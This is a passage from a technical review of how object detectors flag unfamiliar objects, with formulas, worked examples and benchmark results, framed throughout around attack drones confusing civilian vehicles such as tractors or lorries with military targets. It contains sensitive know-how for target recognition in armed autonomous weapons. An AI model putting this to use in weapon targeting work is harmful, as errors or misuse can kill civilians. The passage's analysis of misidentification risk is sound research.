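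Unfamiliar objects that resembled known ones were both easier to detect and easier to mistake for a known class. A detector trained on horses will readily draw a box around a zebra because it has learned to detect that shape, and the same resemblance gives "horse" a high score.

AUROC and FPR95 did not show this pattern. With a score called GEN, Faster R-CNN reported 14% of the near COCO objects as listed classes and 9% of the far ones, even though its FPR95 was worse on the far objects (55%) than on the near ones (45%). The GEN check was slightly worse at rejecting boxes in the far pictures, but the detector had drawn boxes around less than half as many of the objects there.

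"Unknown" flags were also less reliable in the farther pictures. With the same detector and score, unknown precision (the share of these flags counted as correct) was 74% for the near COCO set and 23% for the farther one. Some flags counted as wrong may have marked real objects that nobody had labelled. Even so, a drone that paused for an operator's decision on every flag would often pause when no unfamiliar object was there.

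These rates may understate how often detectors report entirely new objects as known ones. Ammar and colleagues point out that many VOC training photographs contain unlabelled COCO objects from outside the 20 classes. Training treats unlabelled areas as background, so a detector may have learned to ignore laptops and benches before anyone tests it on them. A vehicle that entered service last month would not be in the training photographs, so the detector would not have learned to ignore it in this way.

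### Good boxes with the wrong class

When a detector fails to flag a helicopter as unknown, it may have missed the helicopter, placed the box badly, or placed the box well and called it an aeroplane. To separate these cases, Ammar and colleagues assembled 228,153 road photographs with 50 listed classes and 113 unfamiliar ones, and kept every picture of an unfamiliar object out of training. They measured average precision, which summarises precision and recall over all thresholds and has a maximum of 100, in three ways. The first ignores the class and scores only the boxes. The second counts any class in the right broad category as correct, so "aeroplane" is correct for a helicopter. The third and strictest counts only the label "unknown" as correct.

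On pictures containing only unfamiliar objects, the paper's own detector, OW-DETR++, scored 56 for drawing boxes around the objects, 38 for assigning them broad categories and 9 for labelling them "unknown". It found many of the objects and often gave them a related class, but seldom recognised them as unfamiliar.

OpenDet had the opposite result, with 33 for boxes and 45 for "unknown". The box figure was low largely because OpenDet often drew two boxes around one object, one with a listed class and one marked unknown, and the second box counts as a false report when classes are ignored. Hosoya and colleagues saw the same double detections in their tests.

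Double detections are a problem for a drone because guidance software that checks only for target reports will find one even when an "unknown" box overlaps it. Developers have to decide which box takes priority, and keeping the one with more evidence can fail. *Beyond Proposals* (2026) describes a detector that resolves such conflicts by examining the whole region around the object. When the region looked more like a listed class, this step could remove the correct "unknown" response and keep the wrong class.

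### Unfamiliar vehicles and newer networks

Hosoya and colleagues ran a test closer to a drone's task, in which the known and unfamiliar objects were all vehicles. They divided 24 vehicle types from OpenImages into four groups of six, trained a Faster R-CNN detector on one group and treated the other 18 types as unknown. One of the four groups consisted of tanks, submarines, jet skis, snowmobiles, unicycles and carts. They used a simple rule to label an object unknown unless its highest class score was at least 15 times the second highest.

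At the threshold that found 80% of the listed vehicles, WI for the tank group was 0.52, meaning that the detector mistook an unfamiliar vehicle for a listed one 52 times for every 100 other reports of a listed vehicle. WI for the other three groups was between 0.19 and 0.30. The tank group had the fewest training pictures, 3,900 compared with 43,270 for the largest group. Its vehicles were probably also rarer in the test pictures, which raises WI by itself. The 0.52 covers all six types, so it is not an error rate for tanks, but it shows that unfamiliar vehicles can account for a large share of a detector's reports even with a check in place.

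The same check worked much worse on vehicles than on animals. Its average precision for unknown objects was 34 for animals and 16 for vehicles. Three methods designed for unknown objects did no better than this simple check on either.

Better image features do not necessarily stop a classifier from accepting unfamiliar objects as known. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, trained classifiers on 50 aircraft variants and tested them on 50 others. Of the unfamiliar aircraft to which the classifier gave a confidence of at least 0.9, it accepted 48% as known when it used ResNet-50, an older network, and 87% when it used DINOv2, a newer and stronger one.

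The comparison exaggerates the harm from better features. The ResNet-50 system correctly identified and accepted only 10% of the aircraft it had been trained on, against 50% for DINOv2, and a system that rejects nearly everything will make few false acceptances. Still, DINOv2 was plainly not safe by default. Chen and colleagues reduced its false acceptance rate from 87% to 7% by also checking whether an image was close enough to training examples of its predicted class, but the system then rejected 70% of the known aircraft. A drone with those error rates would avoid engaging most lookalikes, but it would also decline to engage most of its real targets.

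Recent detectors that flag unknown objects can also miss those that score highly as a known class. The detector in *Beyond Known Objects* (2026) labels a box unknown only if its class score is low and its objectness score is high. It would therefore report a harvester with a tank score of 0.94 as a tank.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *Hyperbolic Geometry for Open-World Object Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery* that detectors also often mistake unfamiliar objects in overhead images for similar known classes, or ignore them as background. Many of these objects are new types within a known class, such as a new type of destroyer within the class of warships. These tests don't show how often a small drone's detector makes this mistake at low altitude, because none of them used a drone's camera, distance or class list.

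### Which errors matter for a weapon

Self-driving car researchers treat an ignored object as a serious failure because a car can hit a cow that its detector did not report. An attack drone looking for vehicles should ignore the cow, so the low unknown recall in these tests is less worrying for a weapon than for a car, unless the ignored object is a person near the target.

Confusing two classes within the same broad category is more serious for an armed drone than for a self-driving car. Ammar and colleagues consider it acceptable in some uses for a detector to call a helicopter an aeroplane. A car needs to avoid either one. But a drone that mistakes a civilian lorry for a military truck may attack it, even though both are vehicles.

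An average error rate over all unfamiliar objects can hide this danger. Suppose a developer tests a drone on 900 cows, sheds and trees and on 100 civilian vehicles, such as tractors, buses and harvesters. If the detector reports 5% of the cows, sheds and trees as targets and 45% of the vehicles, the overall error rate is only 9%. A useful test would measure the rate separately for each kind of lookalike, and would include the vehicles that farmers, bus companies and ambulance crews use where the drone will fly.

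## Scores that flag unfamiliar objects in a detector already trained

When a detector labels tractors as tanks, the easiest remedy is to compute a second score for each bounding box without changing the network. The ordinary score ranks the listed classes, while the second estimates whether the object belongs to any of them. If the second score is too low, software changes the label to "unknown". Researchers call such methods post hoc because they work on a network that is already trained.

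The check runs after the detector has discarded weak boxes and duplicates. For each remaining box, the software reduces the logits or the features to one number, S, and compares it with a threshold τ. A high S means the object looks familiar. If S is below τ, the drone treats the object as unknown. Otherwise, it keeps the class the detector reported.

Developers usually set τ using only pictures of listed objects. They often choose the value that 95% of detections in ordinary test pictures exceed, as Montoya and colleagues did. A drone with this setting rejects about one in twenty of the real targets it detects. The method is convenient because it requires no unfamiliar objects, but that also means it doesn't limit how many of them pass.

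### Scores computed from the logits

The oldest score of this kind is the maximum softmax probability, S = max_k p_k. This is the detector's own confidence, held to a stricter threshold. Both the harvester with logits 5, 2 and 1 and the tank with logits 8, 5 and 4 get 0.94, so the score cannot separate them.

The energy score keeps the information that softmax removes:

S = log Σ_k exp(z_k)

Many papers put a minus sign in front, so that low energy means familiar. For the two vehicles, the formula gives

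harvester: log(148.4 + 7.4 + 2.7) = 5.07

tank: log(2981.0 + 148.4 + 54.6) = 8.07

A threshold of 6.5 now accepts the tank and rejects the harvester. The largest logit alone, 8 for the tank and 5 for the harvester, would do nearly as well, because with three classes the energy score exceeds it by at most log 3, or about 1.1. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) explain in *Open-Set Recognition* that both scores work better than softmax because unfamiliar objects tend to produce weaker features overall, which lowers all the logits, and softmax cancels most of this difference.

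The energy score can fail to flag a closer lookalike. Suppose a tracked excavator with its boom raised has logits of 8.2, 4 and 3. Its energy score is 8.22, higher than the real tank's, so any threshold that accepts the tank also accepts the excavator. A threshold of 6.5 would accept the excavator but reject a tank under a net if the tank's highest logit were only 5, because its score would be at most 6.1.

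### Scores computed from the features

Other scores use the features *f* from which the detector computes its logits. The Mahalanobis distance compares them with the average features μ_c of each class c:

S = −min_c (f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c)

Σ is a covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies within a class and which features vary together. Its inverse gives more weight to deviations in features that usually vary little. If the features vary independently, the expression is a sum of squared deviations, each measured in standard deviations.

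With the invented features, the harvester and the tank under a net both had a tank logit of 5, but their distances from the average tank separate them easily. Suppose that each feature has a standard deviation of 1. The harvester differs from the average tank by 0.5 in the tube, 2 in the turret and 6 in the reel, so its squared distance is 0.25 + 4 + 36 = 40.25. A real tank's squared distance averages about 5, because each of the five features contributes about 1. The tank under a net also lacks the turret and part of the tube, but it has no reel, so its squared distance is only 4.25.

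This works only if the network has a feature that responds to the reel. Without one, the two vehicles have identical features, so the harvester's squared distance is also 4.25 and no formula applied to those features can tell the vehicles apart.

A class average can also be misleading. If half the training pictures show tanks from the side and half from overhead, the average lies between the two groups, where there may be no tanks at all. Nearest-neighbour scores avoid this problem by storing the features of many training examples and measuring the distance to the k-th closest:

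S = −‖f − f_(k)‖

An object between the two groups is then far from every stored tank. But the computer must store the examples and search them for every box.

Hybrid scores combine features and logits. One of them, ViM (virtual-logit matching), first finds the directions in which the training features vary most. It then measures the length r of the part of *f* that lies outside those directions, and turns it into an extra logit αr for an imaginary "unfamiliar" class. The constant α makes this extra logit equal, on average over the training data, to the highest ordinary logit. The softmax probability of the extra class measures how unfamiliar the object is:

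p = exp(αr) / (Σ_k exp(z_k) + exp(αr))

If the tank's extra logit is 8, its probability of being unfamiliar is 0.48. A harvester whose r is 1.5 times the tank's has an extra logit of 12 and a probability of 0.999. Another hybrid, ReAct, caps unusually strong features before computing the logits, so that one extreme feature alone can't produce a high score.

### What the detector has to supply

Scores based on logits need all the logits for a box, including those of the losing classes. Feature scores also need a list of features for that box. Faster R-CNN and RT-DETR both produce such a list just before the final layer, and an engineer can save it with the box.

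YOLOv8 has no final fully connected layer, and Montoya and colleagues found no set of features that they could link directly to one reported object, so they ran only three standard scores on it: softmax, energy and GEN, which uses all the softmax probabilities. They also tried their own score, LaRD, which uses an earlier layer. With LaRD, YOLOv8 reported 25% of the unfamiliar objects resembling the listed classes as listed objects, compared with 32% with the softmax score.

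A developer could avoid the obstacle by averaging the features of an earlier layer within each box. Lee, Park and Kang (2026), in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, did this with Deformable DETR, which also predicts its boxes directly, but they did not test a YOLO model.

### The best score depends on the detector

The table shows how well the standard scores worked in tests by Montoya and colleagues. It gives the share of "near" unfamiliar objects from COCO that detectors trained on the 20 VOC classes still reported as one of those classes.

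| Score | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv8 | RT-DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effective check | 45% | 44% | 24% |
| Softmax | 34% | 32% | 3% |
| Energy | 16% | 44% | 24% |
| Mahalanobis | 45% | not tested | 1% |
| Nearest neighbour | 40% | not tested | 1% |
| ViM | 38% | not tested | 4% |

Energy was the best of these scores on Faster R-CNN but had no effect on the other two detectors. The Mahalanobis distance had no effect on Faster R-CNN but removed nearly all of RT-DETR's errors. A score chosen for its results on one detector could therefore give no protection on another.

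The poor results for energy probably have to do with how the detectors compute their scores. The sum inside the energy formula is the denominator of softmax, which Faster R-CNN uses. YOLOv8 and RT-DETR use sigmoids, so their training never involves that sum. Lee and colleagues left the softmax and energy scores out of their tests of Deformable DETR because it also uses sigmoids.

RT-DETR's low error rates also depend on the pictures. On near objects from OpenImages, the error rate was 25% instead of 3% with the softmax score, and 6% instead of 1% with the Mahalanobis distance.

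### Better distances

The Mahalanobis distance has the weakness that it depends on the overall strength of the features. Suppose the average tank has two features with values 4 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 2. A faint unfamiliar object with features 1 and 1 has a squared distance of 2.25, while a very clear tank with features 8 and 2 has a squared distance of 4.25. The unfamiliar object is therefore scored as closer to the average tank than the clear tank is.

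Müller and Hein's *Mahalanobis++* (2025) fixes this by dividing each list of features by its length before computing distances. The clear tank then matches the average tank exactly because their features are in the same proportions, while the unfamiliar object does not match. In all their tests, this version beat both nearest-neighbour distance and cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of two feature lists.

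Lee and colleagues adopted this step in PLUM, a score designed for detectors, and changed two other things. One was to take the features from the end of the backbone, the general-purpose part of the network, instead of from the layers that follow it. Those later layers are trained only to find and name the listed classes, so their training does nothing to preserve information about other objects. For example, a harvester's reel might produce a clear response in the backbone and almost none in the final features.

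They also compared each box only with boxes of similar size, because distance varies with a box's size, and with whether the edge of the picture cuts it off, even for listed objects. Their simplest illustration has equal numbers of small and large boxes. The average distance of familiar boxes is 10 for small ones and 0 for large ones, and unfamiliar boxes average 2 more in each group. A single threshold for all boxes flags none of the large unfamiliar ones, and the AUROC is 0.71. With a separate threshold for each size, it is 0.92.

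PLUM puts boxes into eight groups, from four size levels and contact or no contact with the edge. It ranks the score S of a new box among the scores of n reference boxes from the same group:

u = (1 + number of reference scores no higher than S) / (n + 1)

If the group has 199 reference boxes and 3 of them score no higher than the new box, u is 4/200, or 0.02. A threshold of 0.05 would flag the box as unfamiliar. In one published example, Faster R-CNN classified a giraffe as a horse with a confidence of 0.96. The giraffe's u was 0.002, while a real horse's was 0.92.

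Statisticians call this a conformal test. It guarantees that the chance of rejecting a listed object is at most 5% in every group, provided the reference boxes and the new boxes come from the same conditions. In driving scenes, a single threshold rejected between 0% and 37% of listed objects, depending on the group, while PLUM rejected between 2.6% and 5.8%. A target's box shrinks with distance, so on a drone a single threshold might reject many targets at one distance and almost none at another.

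The guarantee covers only listed objects. It does not limit how many unfamiliar objects pass, and it no longer holds when conditions change, for example if all the reference pictures show summer fields and the drone flies over snow.

The next table compares PLUM with the standard scores on the same Faster R-CNN detectors. The unfamiliar pictures come from COCO, and a lower FPR95 is better.

| Score | VOC classes: FPR95 | VOC classes: AUROC | Driving scenes: FPR95 | Driving scenes: AUROC |
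|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 72% | 0.83 | 81% | 0.76 |
| Energy | 57% | 0.84 | 60% | 0.77 |
| Mahalanobis | 97% | 0.58 | 57% | 0.88 |
| Nearest neighbour | 60% | 0.85 | 43% | 0.90 |
| ViM | 92% | 0.75 | 46% | 0.90 |
| PLUM | 44% | 0.91 | 24% | 0.95 |

Both changes were necessary. With the detector's final features, the normalised distance had an AUROC of 0.58 on the VOC classes, averaged over COCO and OpenImages. Taking the features from the backbone instead raised this to 0.74, comparing boxes within groups raised it to 0.65, and making both changes raised it to 0.93. The choice of layer therefore explains much of the Mahalanobis distance's poor record on Faster R-CNN. It does not explain everything, because the final features of RT-DETR worked very well for Montoya and colleagues, while those of Deformable DETR did no better than chance on the VOC classes.

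The exact figures are uncertain because Lee and colleagues used the older benchmark, in which some of the "unfamiliar" pictures contain people and dining tables. They also tested boxes that contained no object, to check whether scores respond to the object or to the style of the picture. PLUM barely distinguished these empty boxes in most comparisons, but it separated them with an AUROC of 0.74 for VOC against OpenImages, so part of its success there came from the style of the pictures. SAFE, a rival method that trains a small extra network on the detector's features, relied on picture style much more. Its AUROC on COCO fell by 28 points when the familiar objects also came from COCO pictures.

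In the VOC test with COCO pictures, PLUM accepted 44% of the false detections, the highest share in its four tests with Faster R-CNN. It was weakest in that test on the smallest boxes, where its AUROC was 0.85. In one published failure, Faster R-CNN reported a zebra as a horse and PLUM accepted the detection.

### The argument that these scores measure the wrong thing

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that better formulas cannot solve the problem. Logit-based scores measure doubt about which listed class is correct, while feature-based scores measure distance from the training examples in a space the network learned for sorting them. Neither is the probability that an object comes from outside the list.

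A detector can be unsure about a familiar object as well as confident about an unfamiliar one. An infantry fighting vehicle, which is a troop carrier with a turret and a gun, might get logits of 6.5 for carrier and 7 for tank. Its softmax score would then be 0.62, low enough for a strict threshold to reject it, even though carriers are one of the detector's known classes. Li and colleagues found the same effect in ImageNet photographs that fit several labels. Networks were much less certain about these photographs than about others of familiar objects, and logit scores separated them from photographs of unfamiliar objects with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

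By contrast, Li and colleagues trained a small network to tell cars from trucks, then tested it on images of dogs. It classified many of the dogs as trucks, with confidence scores that overlapped completely with those for real trucks. The features that separate trucks from cars were also present in dogs, and training did not require the network to learn any others.

Mahalanobis distance failed in a similar experiment. A network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks identified 95% of its test pictures correctly. The features of dog pictures fell almost entirely among those of cats, and the distance separated dogs from the three known classes with an AUROC of 0.54. Training had not required the network to learn features that distinguish dogs from cats, just as training on tanks, carriers and trucks does not require a detector to learn features that distinguish tanks from excavators.

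Li and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar pictures to find out how much of the error better formulas could remove. Real systems can't be trained this way, because their developers don't know which unfamiliar objects will appear. Even with this advantage, the classifier could not fully separate familiar pictures from a difficult set of unfamiliar ImageNet pictures. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible, and it was still more than 5% with the largest network, DINOv2, which had learned from internet-scale data.

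"Irreducible" is a little strong, because a non-linear classifier might separate the groups better, and a different network would have different features. But the experiment does show that much of the error in ordinary scores has another cause. Usually only some features help to identify a particular kind of unfamiliar object, and the rest add noise. When Li and colleagues used the unfamiliar pictures to select the most useful combinations of features, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 points on average. But combinations chosen for one set of unfamiliar pictures made results worse on others. A developer who tuned a score on tractors might likewise make it worse at rejecting cranes.

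Two ways of combining scores, ViM and a simple sum of the softmax and Mahalanobis scores, beat both individual scores on some sets of pictures but not on others. Li and colleagues also object to methods that measure how much several plausible versions of a network disagree. Such disagreement shrinks as the training data grows, because the data leaves less room for the versions to differ. With unlimited pictures of tanks and trucks it would disappear, even though the detector could still encounter unfamiliar objects such as tractors.

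Each of four logit scores had an average FPR95 of over 60% across 14 networks and three sets of unfamiliar pictures. Large networks did better. On the difficult ImageNet set, the rate was between 83% and 86% for ResNet-18, a small network, and between 45% and 56% for the largest version of DINOv2. A small drone's computer is much more likely to run a network the size of ResNet-18.

In a partial reply, Balachandran (2026) argues in *Decodable but Not Detectable* that some apparent failures come from badly built tests. In one test on scanned documents, a feature-based method had an AUROC of 0.33, far worse than chance. The "unfamiliar" class was memos, but memos were in both the network's training data and the method's reference examples. After Balachandran removed them and retrained the network, the AUROC was 0.91. This mistake can't explain the result with dogs, because Li and colleagues'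 training data contained no dogs. Balachandran describes the two findings as complementary, and other results in his paper support Li and colleagues' critique. In 19 corrected tests, a classifier that had seen labelled examples of the unfamiliar class reached an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, and no method without such examples matched it.

### Whether better classifiers reject better

Vaze and colleagues report a more encouraging result for developers. They trained networks on some of a dataset's classes and tested whether the networks could reject the rest. Networks that were more accurate on the known classes also tended to be better at rejecting unknown ones, as measured by AUROC. The correlation was 0.95 across several small datasets and three training methods. Across a wide range of networks trained on ImageNet, it was 0.88 when the unknown classes were similar to the known ones and 0.63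 when they were not. Within one family of networks, it was at least 0.99 in both cases.

This suggests that a simple remedy is to train the ordinary classifier better. Vaze and colleagues trained theirs for longer, with more varied versions of the pictures and slightly softened labels. On a set of small photographs with 20 known and 180 unknown classes, the AUROC of the plain softmax score rose from 0.58 to 0.83. Using the largest logit instead added only 0.003. The improved baseline matched or beat most of the elaborate methods designed for the task.

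Li and colleagues' own data partly support this. Across 54 networks, accuracy and rejection rose together until accuracy reached about 75%. Above that, the results varied more and depended more on the pictures used in early training than on accuracy. Some of the best networks had already trained on the supposedly unfamiliar classes, an exception that Vaze and colleagues had also noticed.

The evidence from detectors is thin. On the VOC classes, RT-DETR had an average precision of 70 against 49 for Faster R-CNN, and it also made fewer errors on near COCO objects. This pattern did not hold in the driving scenes, where RT-DETR made more errors at a similar accuracy.

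The two groups disagree mainly about whether the trend leads to an acceptable error rate. Vaze and colleagues also took a network trained on 50 aircraft types and tested it on types it had not seen. The largest logit separated the easier unknown types from the known ones with an AUROC of 0.91, and the types most like the known ones with an AUROC of 0.82. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that keeps 95% of the known aircraft would accept about 41% of the easier unknown types and 63% of the harder ones. A civilian lorry seen by a detector trained on military trucks is closer to the harder group.

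## Training a detector to recognise what it does not know

Scores added after training can't make up for features that the network never learned. Developers can instead change the training, either by including examples of objects the detector should reject or by teaching it tighter boundaries around its known classes, so that it classes more objects as "unknown". These methods usually reduce accuracy on the known classes.

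### An output for "unknown"

OpenMax, the method of Bendale and Boult, leaves the network's weights alone but fits a statistical model to its training data. For each class, it averages the logits of the training pictures that the network classified correctly, then measures how far each of those pictures lies from the average. It keeps the 20 largest distances and fits a Weibull distribution to them, a curve that statisticians use for extreme values. For a new picture at distance d from the average of class c, the curve gives the probability that the picture is too far away to belong to the class:

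q_c = 1 − exp(−((d − τ_c) / λ_c)^κ_c)

The constants τ_c, λ_c and κ_c come from the fit. OpenMax then moves the share q_c from the class's logit to the logit of a new "unknown" class. It does this for the ten classes with the highest logits, moving smaller shares from the lower-ranked ones.

Suppose the harvester, with its logits of 5, 2 and 1, has a q of 0.8 for tank. If only the top class's logit is adjusted, the tank logit falls from 5 to 1 and the "unknown" logit becomes 4. Softmax then gives "unknown" a probability of 0.81 and tank 0.04.

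Bendale and Boult proved that this limits open-space risk, measured in the space of logits. They tested it on 50,000 pictures from a thousand known classes, 15,000 pictures of unknown objects and 15,000 fooling images. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of these 80,000 pictures correctly than softmax with its best threshold, a gain of about 4%. When the curve was fitted to more than 20 distances, OpenMax rejected more unknown pictures, but also more known ones.

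OpenMax may work less well with a short class list. In a network with a thousand classes, a picture of a hammerhead also raises the logits of other sharks and of whales, and an object that doesn't fit this pattern is easy to spot. A detector with three classes outputs only three logits, so a harvester and a partly hidden tank may produce the same logits.

### Real non-targets

Outlier exposure, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in 2018, adds pictures of non-targets to the training data and penalises the network for being confident about them. With K listed classes, the loss is

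L = mean over known objects of (−log p_y) + λ × mean over outliers of (−(1/K) Σ_k log p_k)

The first term is the ordinary loss, where p_y is the score of the correct class. The second term is smallest when all K scores are equal, and λ sets its weight. The second term is 2.4 for the harvester, whose scores are 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02, and would be 1.1 if the three scores were equal.

A simpler version is possible with detectors, because they already learn to give low scores to background. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in YOLO-based Object Detection Models*, He, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 2,000 photographs of objects that resemble listed classes. They then continued training three detectors on the detectors' original data plus these photographs, treating every object in the new photographs as background.

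The table shows false reports on 1,000 pictures of near unfamiliar objects, at a score threshold of 0.25. None of the object types in these pictures appeared among the training outliers. The last column shows the results when a nearest-neighbour check is added after retraining.

| Detector | Original training data | Before | After retraining | With check as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10 | VOC | 946 | 326 | 134 |
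| YOLOv10 | Driving scenes | 701 | 133 | 80 |
| Faster R-CNN | VOC | 2,150 | 1,201 | 710 |
| Faster R-CNN | Driving scenes | 2,576 | 394 | 207 |
| RT-DETR | VOC | 2,311 | 964 | 386 |
| RT-DETR | Driving scenes | 3,145 | 967 | 525 |

Retraining alone removed between 44% and 85% of the false reports. These percentages come from counts of boxes, so they measure how much the errors fell but not what share of unfamiliar objects the detector still reports. The retrained network runs at the same speed as before, which makes retraining attractive for a small computer.

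YOLOv10 lost about one point of average precision on driving scenes. The loss may be larger for a drone with a fixed threshold, because average precision covers all thresholds. For example, before retraining Faster R-CNN, He and colleagues changed it to discard any box in which background had the highest score. On driving scenes, this change lowered average precision by only about one point, but recall fell from 72% to 64%.

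They also found almost no loss on objects smaller than 32 by 32 pixels, but average precision on those objects was only about 3 out of 100 to begin with, so it had little room to fall. The result is therefore weak evidence about detecting a truck from a kilometre away.

The choice of outliers affects how well retraining works. In one comparison, YOLOv10 made 770 false reports on near objects before retraining. This fell to 143 when the outliers were the candidates closest in meaning to the listed classes, and to 226 when they were the most distant. But accuracy fell slightly more with the closer outliers.

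### Invented outliers

VOS, which Du and colleagues published with the flawed benchmark described earlier, needs no pictures of non-targets. During training, it fits a bell-shaped distribution to the box features of each class, draws random points from it and keeps the least likely ones as "virtual outliers". If tanks average 2 on the turret feature with a standard deviation of 0.5, a virtual outlier might have 0.4. An extra loss then trains the network to give real objects and virtual outliers different energy scores.

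*OSR-ViT* (Inkawhich, Inkawhich and colleagues, 2024) compared VOS with an ordinary Faster R-CNN. VOS was better at telling VOC objects from other objects, raising the AUROC from 0.73 to 0.79 without reducing accuracy on the listed classes. On overhead pictures of ships, the AUROC rose by only 0.01, and accuracy fell by about one point.

Virtual outliers consist of features the network already has, so they can't teach it to respond to a harvester's reel. They also affect only how the detector classifies a box, not whether it draws one. In *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) trained VOS on driving scenes and tested it on photographs of real road obstacles, where it found only 16 of 557.

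Ilyas and colleagues' own method puts the outliers into the training pictures. They asked ChatGPT for objects that would be unusual in a street and used the answers to arrive at 90 types. An image generator then painted these objects into driving scenes, either on empty road or in place of a car or another listed object. A separate detector, which searches for objects named in text, checked each result and drew a box around the painted object. They then trained a detector on these scenes with one extra class for all the painted objects.

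The detector found 474 of the 557 obstacles, or 85%. Its average precision on the listed classes was 40.6, compared with 42.2 for a detector trained without outliers. In a similar comparison, average precision fell most for classes that were rare in the training data and that the generator had often painted over. It fell by 3.5 points for bicycles and 3.2 for trailers, but by 1.2 for cars. A drone's detector might also lose the most precision on its rarest target types. Using only a quarter of the painted scenes kept most of the benefit and lowered average precision by just 0.4 points.

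Twenty of the 90 types also appeared in the test pictures. Removing those 20 from training lowered the main detector's average precision for unfamiliar objects by at most 1.5 points, so most of what it had learned carried over to types it had not seen. Bad labels were a larger risk. In 1,307 cases, the generator was supposed to replace a car but painted another car. Leaving these cars in the training data, labelled as outliers, lowered average precision for cars from 54.7 to 51.0.

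### Room around the known classes

OpenDet, the detector of Han, Ren and colleagues, in *Expanding Low-Density Latent Regions for Open-Set Object Detection*, learns an "unknown" class without any examples of one. One loss pulls the features of each class together and pushes different classes apart, which leaves more empty space between them. A second loss trains the "unknown" output on ordinary labelled objects. It removes the correct class c* from the softmax and rewards the network when "unknown" gets most of what remains:

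p'_u = exp(z_u) / Σ_{j ≠ c*} exp(z_j)

L_u = −p(1 − p) log p'_u

Here z_u is the "unknown" logit and p is the ordinary score of the correct class. Suppose a real tank has logits of 5 for tank, 2 for carrier, 1 for truck and 1 for "unknown". With the tank logit left out, "unknown" gets a share of only 0.21, so training raises its logit. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when p is 0.5, which concentrates the training on uncertain cases. Over time, "unknown" becomes the second choice for a tank, and it can score highest when the evidence that an object is a tank is weak.

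Wang, Zhao and colleagues, in *Towards Evidential and Class Separable Open Set Object Detection*, replaced softmax with a measure of total evidence. Their network outputs a non-negative amount of evidence e_k for each of K classes, and its uncertainty is

u = K / (K + Σ_k e_k)

With evidence of 90, 5 and 2 for three classes, the uncertainty u is 0.03. With a tenth as much evidence for each class (9, 0.5 and 0.2), each class's share of the total is the same, but u rises to 0.24. The detector labels an object unknown when u is above a threshold.

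ORE is an early detector for open-world detection, a task in which a detector finds unknown objects, people later name them, and the detector learns them as new classes. It gets its "unknown" examples from the background of its training pictures, by choosing the boxes with the highest objectness scores among those that overlap no labelled object. A tractor parked behind a tank could become an example without anyone labelling it, but so could a shadow or a shed door.

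The next table compares these detectors on 5,000 VOC pictures and 5,000 COCO pictures that include 20 unlisted classes. A-OSE is the number of open-set errors, and WI is measured at the threshold at which a detector finds 80% of listed objects. The last column is average precision on the VOC pictures alone.

| Detector | A-OSE | WI | Listed classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 15,118 | 0.184 | 80.1 |
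| Faster R-CNN, score threshold raised to 0.1 | 11,941 | 0.188 | 80.0 |
| ORE | 12,811 | 0.182 | 79.8 |
| OpenDet, as published | 11,286 | 0.150 | 80.0 |
| OpenDet, trained again by Wang and colleagues | 11,737 | 0.119 | 79.2 |
| Evidential detector | 8,989 | 0.116 | 80.0 |

Han and colleagues report that OpenDet reduces A-OSE by 25% to 35% across six tests. In this test the reduction is 25%, but raising Faster R-CNN's threshold alone gives 21%. The improvement in WI is better evidence for OpenDet, because a higher threshold does not produce it. ORE barely improves WI. The evidential detector has the best results in the table but still makes 59% as many open-set errors as the unmodified Faster R-CNN.

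### Adding parts to a trained network

Full retraining of the open-world detectors tested in *Beyond Known Objects* took between 140 and 476 hours on a data-centre processor. The paper's method, NAN-SPOT, leaves the detector unchanged and trains a small add-on in about a minute, using some 400 pictures with labelled unknown objects. The add-on uses the detector's confidence, the size and position of the box, and the sum of the feature strengths divided by the number of active features to estimate whether the box contains any object at all. For example, two active features of strength 3 give an average of 3, while six of strength 1 give an average of 1.

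On a test set with 1,853 unknown objects, NAN-SPOT flagged 39% of them as unknown, slightly more than the best open-world detector. Its A-OSE was 308, compared with 881 for the next best. The add-on probably contributed little to this lower A-OSE, because two versions with different kinds of classifier both scored exactly 308. This suggests that the count depends mainly on the original detector and its score threshold.

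OSR-ViT, which has a co-author at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, uses two networks. The first detects objects of any kind. The second, DINOv2, processes an enlarged crop of each object, and an energy score determines whether the object belongs to a listed class. With VOC as the listed classes, the method raised the AUROC for rejecting unfamiliar objects to between 0.85 and 0.88, depending on the size of DINOv2. Accuracy on the listed classes stayed close to that of Faster R-CNN. The method needs more computing time because the second network has to process up to 100 crops per picture.

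In the harder ship test, Inkawhich and colleagues used overhead photographs with 50 fine-grained classes of ship and treated every category labelled "other" as unfamiliar. OSR-ViT separated ships from background very well, with an AUROC of 0.96, but its AUROC for separating familiar ships from unfamiliar ones was only 0.77, the same as an older method's. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that keeps 95% of familiar ships would also accept about 73% of unfamiliar ones. OSR-ViT's average precision on familiar ships was 58.9, compared with 60.8 for Faster R-CNN.

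### Labelled non-targets for a drone

For a drone's developers, the most practical of these methods is to train the detector on the other objects the drone is likely to meet, such as tractors, harvesters, cows, horses, civilian trucks, buses and wrecks. Target-recognition researchers call such objects confusers when they use them in tests. Developers can label them as background, as He and colleagues did, or give each type its own class. With separate classes, the guidance software can respond to particular objects, for example by breaking off when a bus is next to the target. Separate classes may also help the network learn useful features, as extra classes did in Dietterich and Guyer's experiment.

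This training may need only a modest number of pictures. A driving detector studied by He and colleagues often reported horses as pedestrians. Retraining it with 64 pictures of horses removed more than 60% of the false reports on 1,500 other horse pictures, and using 200 removed more than 80%. Further pictures helped less. Retraining with 100 pictures each of monkeys and cattle also cut the errors on those animals by over 70%.

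An 80% reduction can still leave a dangerous error rate. If a detector reported 45% of tractors as targets, it would still report 9% after such training. Training a drone's detector would also require pictures taken from the height and distance at which the drone operates, and the horse experiment doesn't show how many would be enough.

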